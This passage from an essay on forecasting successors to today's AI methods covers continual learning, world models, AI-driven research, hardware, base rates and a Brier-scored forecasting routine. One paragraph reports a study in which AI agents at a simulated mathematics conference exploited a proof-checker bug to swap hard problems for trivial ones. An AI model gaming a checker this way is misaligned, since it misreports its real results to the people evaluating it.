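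The best-known obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what a network learned before. Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few little-used units. The published evidence for that method mostly concerns a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In experiments by Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Resetting units prevented this decline, but that does not show it would also preserve old knowledge.

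*DelegateEval* (2026) proposes a suitable test of learning on the job. An evaluator checks whether experience from earlier work improves an agent's results on independent new tasks, and whether it keeps its existing abilities. This would count as a shift only if most leading developers also released systems that pass the test by changing their own weights. If none has done so by the end of 2031, the strict form of the forecast will have failed.

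### World models

A world model predicts what will happen in an environment after a given action. A robot with a good world model can compare several actions in advance and choose the one that brings it closest to its goal. Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems, wants them to predict a summary of the next scene rather than every pixel. For example, nobody needs to predict how each leaf will move to plan a walk through a wood.

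LeCun argues from quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the 2 million fibres in the two optic nerves carries 10 bytes a second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

This is more than 50 times the 2 × 10^13 bytes of text that he took as typical for a large language model. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is much less repetitive. It still shows that video could supply far more data than text.

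Unlike Silver and Sutton, LeCun has given a date. At Davos in January 2025 he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. Nearly two of the five years have passed and these models are still central. By June 2025 his group had demonstrated a model, V-JEPA 2, that could plan how a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory should pick up and move objects. The group trained it on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings.

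A grader in January 2030 will have to decide what "central" means, since a robot might use a language model to understand instructions and a world model to move. Sources also differ on whether world models are a paradigm shift. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists them as one. Genewein and colleagues count them as an evolution when they develop inside present systems, but mention explicit world models as a possible shift. Silver and Sutton include world models in their own proposal, so one success could count in favor of both forecasts. LeCun's forecast would be clearly right if the leading general assistants, not only robots, relied on a world model that did not grow out of a language model.

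### A brain-like algorithm

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) begins with a scenario that people often discussed ten or twenty years ago. A small team builds a system that needs little compute and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Byrnes thinks something like this is still plausible. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet, and that a program using it would far outperform language models. He expects such a program to run well enough on existing graphics chips after some software work.

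The brain is good evidence that such learning is possible, but it does not show how close anyone is to copying it. Byrnes also expects the new method to look irrelevant until late in its development. If he is right, the usual signals will be missing until shortly before the shift. Their absence is only weak evidence against him, which makes his forecast hard to test and to act on.

There are small demonstrations outside deep learning. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network, partly inspired by a theory of how the brain works. It solved 13.33% of a public set of visual reasoning puzzles for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic methods, and their program did better when combined with a neural network. A low price at one scale is not evidence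 that a method's advantage will grow.

A fair intermediate test of Byrnes's forecast would be whether a program can learn a wide range of skills on a few graphics cards, without human text and with about as much experience as a person needs. The forecast would be much weaker if descendants of today's language models came to do everything people can do, including founding new fields of science, because the undiscovered algorithm would then be unnecessary.

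### New methods found by AI

AI systems that do AI research might find a successor that no person has proposed, and they could also produce any of the other candidates. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists paradigm shifts and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as separate routes beyond human-level AI, but recursive self-improvement could lead to a paradigm shift.

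In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) dates his first concrete algorithms for self-improvement to his diploma thesis, written when computing cost about 100 million times as much as it does now. He can claim to have described the possibility early. He adds that full self-improvement will also require machines that improve their own hardware.

In at least one small demonstration, a system designed its own reinforcement learning algorithms, which outperformed those that people had designed, according to Silver's account in the blog post *deepmind built an ai that invents*. But people had still decided that the answer would be a reinforcement learning algorithm, and finding a new basic method would require a wider search.

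The companies' own reports differ on how much AI contributes to their research. OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International at the end of November.

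The two companies measured different things, so both reports can be accurate. Suppose AI did 46% of all research work instantly. The other 54% would take as long as before, so research would go at most 1.85 times as fast (1 / 0.54). The real gain would be smaller, since OpenAI's figure covers only certain tasks and people have to check the results. Neither figure measures how often AI has a fundamentally new idea.

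The number of AI researchers could matter more than how fast each one works. Keeping computer chips improving at the same pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues point out that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. These AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

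They would also need a reliable way to judge ideas. In one study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference found a bug in the proof checker that let them swap hard problems for trivial ones. The trick spread quickly, though some agents reported the cheating and staged a boycott. Even without cheating, small tests can mislead because the ranking of methods sometimes changes as models grow. AI will therefore probably speed up inventing methods more than finding out which ones work at full scale.

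The forecast comes true if most leading developers adopt a basic method that an AI system proposed without a person suggesting the approach. A long series of AI-written improvements to transformers would not count, however valuable.

### New hardware

Most forecasts are about three kinds of hardware. Photonic chips calculate with light, quantum computers use quantum states, and neuromorphic chips imitate brain cells. *Are We Waiting for the Next Computational Paradigm?* concludes that all three are still specialised tools. It distinguishes hardware that speeds up existing work, hardware that makes a few new tasks possible, and the rare hardware that leads people to think about computation differently.

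Only that last outcome would count as a shift under the scoring used here. Transistors were a great improvement on vacuum tubes, but programmers went on writing stored programs. Similarly, a photonic chip that trained transformers at a tenth of the cost would strengthen the present method.

Even rivals of the present method are using standard hardware. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, will build its reinforcement learning systems on graphics chips. Sutton's 20-watt target may require different hardware. A forecast of new hardware should specify a market share and a date, such as half the compute for the largest training runs by 2035, and what builders will do differently.

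### Which signals are present?

| Candidate | Measured bottleneck | Small demonstration | Cheaper input | Advantage that grows with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | Yes | Yes | Yes | In games and checkable problems |
| World models | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Brain-like algorithm | Partly | No | Yes | Not shown |
| Methods found by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
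| New hardware | Yes | Yes | Unclear | In special tasks |

Learning from experience has the strongest case and is also the closest to what developers already do. The other proposals lack the signal that best separated past shifts from false alarms.

Some of the researchers who seem to be changing sides have only changed employers. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in April, at a valuation of $5 billion, and has hired four of his former DeepMind colleagues. But Silver, Sutton and LeCun have supported their present ideas for years. It would mean more if the people who built the leading language models gave up pretraining. Some of them, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, have founded companies, but leaving a large company does not show that someone has rejected its methods.

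### How often do shifts happen?

A base rate is a useful starting point before looking at any candidate. Four shifts followed the stored-program computer of 1948, and their first demonstrations came in 1959, 2012, 2018 and 2024. That is four in 76 years, or one every 19 years. If a shift is equally likely in any year, and T is the average number of years between shifts, the chance of at least one in the next five years is

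1 − e^(−5/T)

With T = 19, the chance is 23%. Counting only from 2012 gives two shifts in 12 years, so T = 6 and the chance is 57%. Using a different definition of a shift changes the result even more.

| What counts as a shift | Rate since 1948 | Rate since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The four shifts above | 23% | 57% |
| The four, plus prompting as a separate shift | 28% | 71% |
| Reasoning models counted as part of pretraining | 18% | 34% |
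| Only methods that replaced the old one | 12% | 0% |

The last row counts only machine learning and deep learning. Nothing since 2012 has replaced deep learning, but nobody should conclude that nothing can.

Stopping the count in 2024, just as a shift arrived, also makes shifts look more frequent than they are. Extending it to 2026 lowers the five-year chance from 57% to 51%. Even then, two events provide very little evidence about the rate. A standard 90% confidence interval runs from one shift every 34 years to one every two years, which puts the five-year chance anywhere between 14% and 93%.

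A weak base rate is still a better starting point than none, provided that its definition matches the forecast. For a change about as large as reasoning models, a starting figure of 40% to 50% is defensible. For one as deep as the move to deep learning, about one in eight fits the record better. These figures are for a first demonstration, and the next widely adopted method may already have been demonstrated without attracting much notice.

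### What is different this time

Far more money and people are now available to test ideas than in the past. Allowing for inflation, Ineffable raised about as much in one funding round as Japan's Fifth Generation project spent in ten years. A promising method is now less likely to wait decades for a large enough computer, as neural networks did. Machine learning took 29 years to get from demonstration to the start of adoption, while each of the last three shifts took about one year. More money therefore shortens the warning that a demonstration gives, but it also funds more false alarms.

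Outsiders get less warning of a shift when companies keep their research secret. The evidence for pretraining was mostly public, but outsiders had to wait four months after o1 for DeepSeek's detailed account of how to train a reasoning model. Employees may see the next method long before the public does. Sarma and colleagues observe that competition makes companies reluctant to share even measurements of how much AI speeds up their research.

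Recorded forecasts should give readers useful warning of a shift slightly earlier. Prediction sites now keep dated probabilities, so readers can check which forecasters have been right before and notice when they change their minds. This helps only if someone posts questions about methods, and most questions on these sites are about test scores and human-level AI.

AI's contribution to research probably shortens the warning before a shift, though it is too early to say by how much. If AI agents can find, test and build a new method inside one company, steps that outsiders used to follow through several years of papers could happen privately within months. Google DeepMind's report suggests this has not happened yet.

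### A forecasting routine

Anyone can keep a record that a later grader could use. It takes a few minutes for each forecast.

1. Write one sentence that says what builders will stop doing and what they will do instead. To find candidates, the essay *Paradigms for computation* suggests imagining that the present approach has broken down and working back to its weakest point. Its main example is the limits that logicians proved for fixed programs. Some people concluded that computers could never do mathematics. The theorems were correct, but the programs in them did not learn from the world.
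2. Say which grades the forecast is claiming: possibility, direction, mechanism, date or consequences.
3. Give one date for the first demonstration and another for adoption.
4. Attach a probability to each date. Start from the base rate for the same kind of shift, then adjust it for the signals.
5. Describe the test and name someone else to judge it.
6. Set a review date, and list events that should prompt an earlier review. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.
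7. Keep every forecast in its original wording, including the ones that fail.

An entry on continual learning might look like this. The 30% is only an illustration.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | Developers will stop freezing a model's weights at release, and models will keep learning as they work |
| Grades claimed | Direction and date |
| Date | Adoption by 31 December 2031 |
| Probability | 30% |
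| Test | Three of the five leading developers sell such a model, and it improves on new tasks without losing old skills |
| Judge | A named person with no stake in the result |
| Review | Every six months |

When the date arrives, subtract the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) from the probability and square the result. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. The entry above would score 0.49 if the forecast came true and 0.09 if it did not, whereas a person who always said 50% would score 0.25 either way. Over ten such forecasts, of which three came true, the average would be

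(3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21

That is slightly better than giving every forecast a 50% chance, but ten forecasts are too few to prove skill. A forecaster should also leave a dated copy with someone else, which would have made Amodei's 2017 memo much easier to grade.
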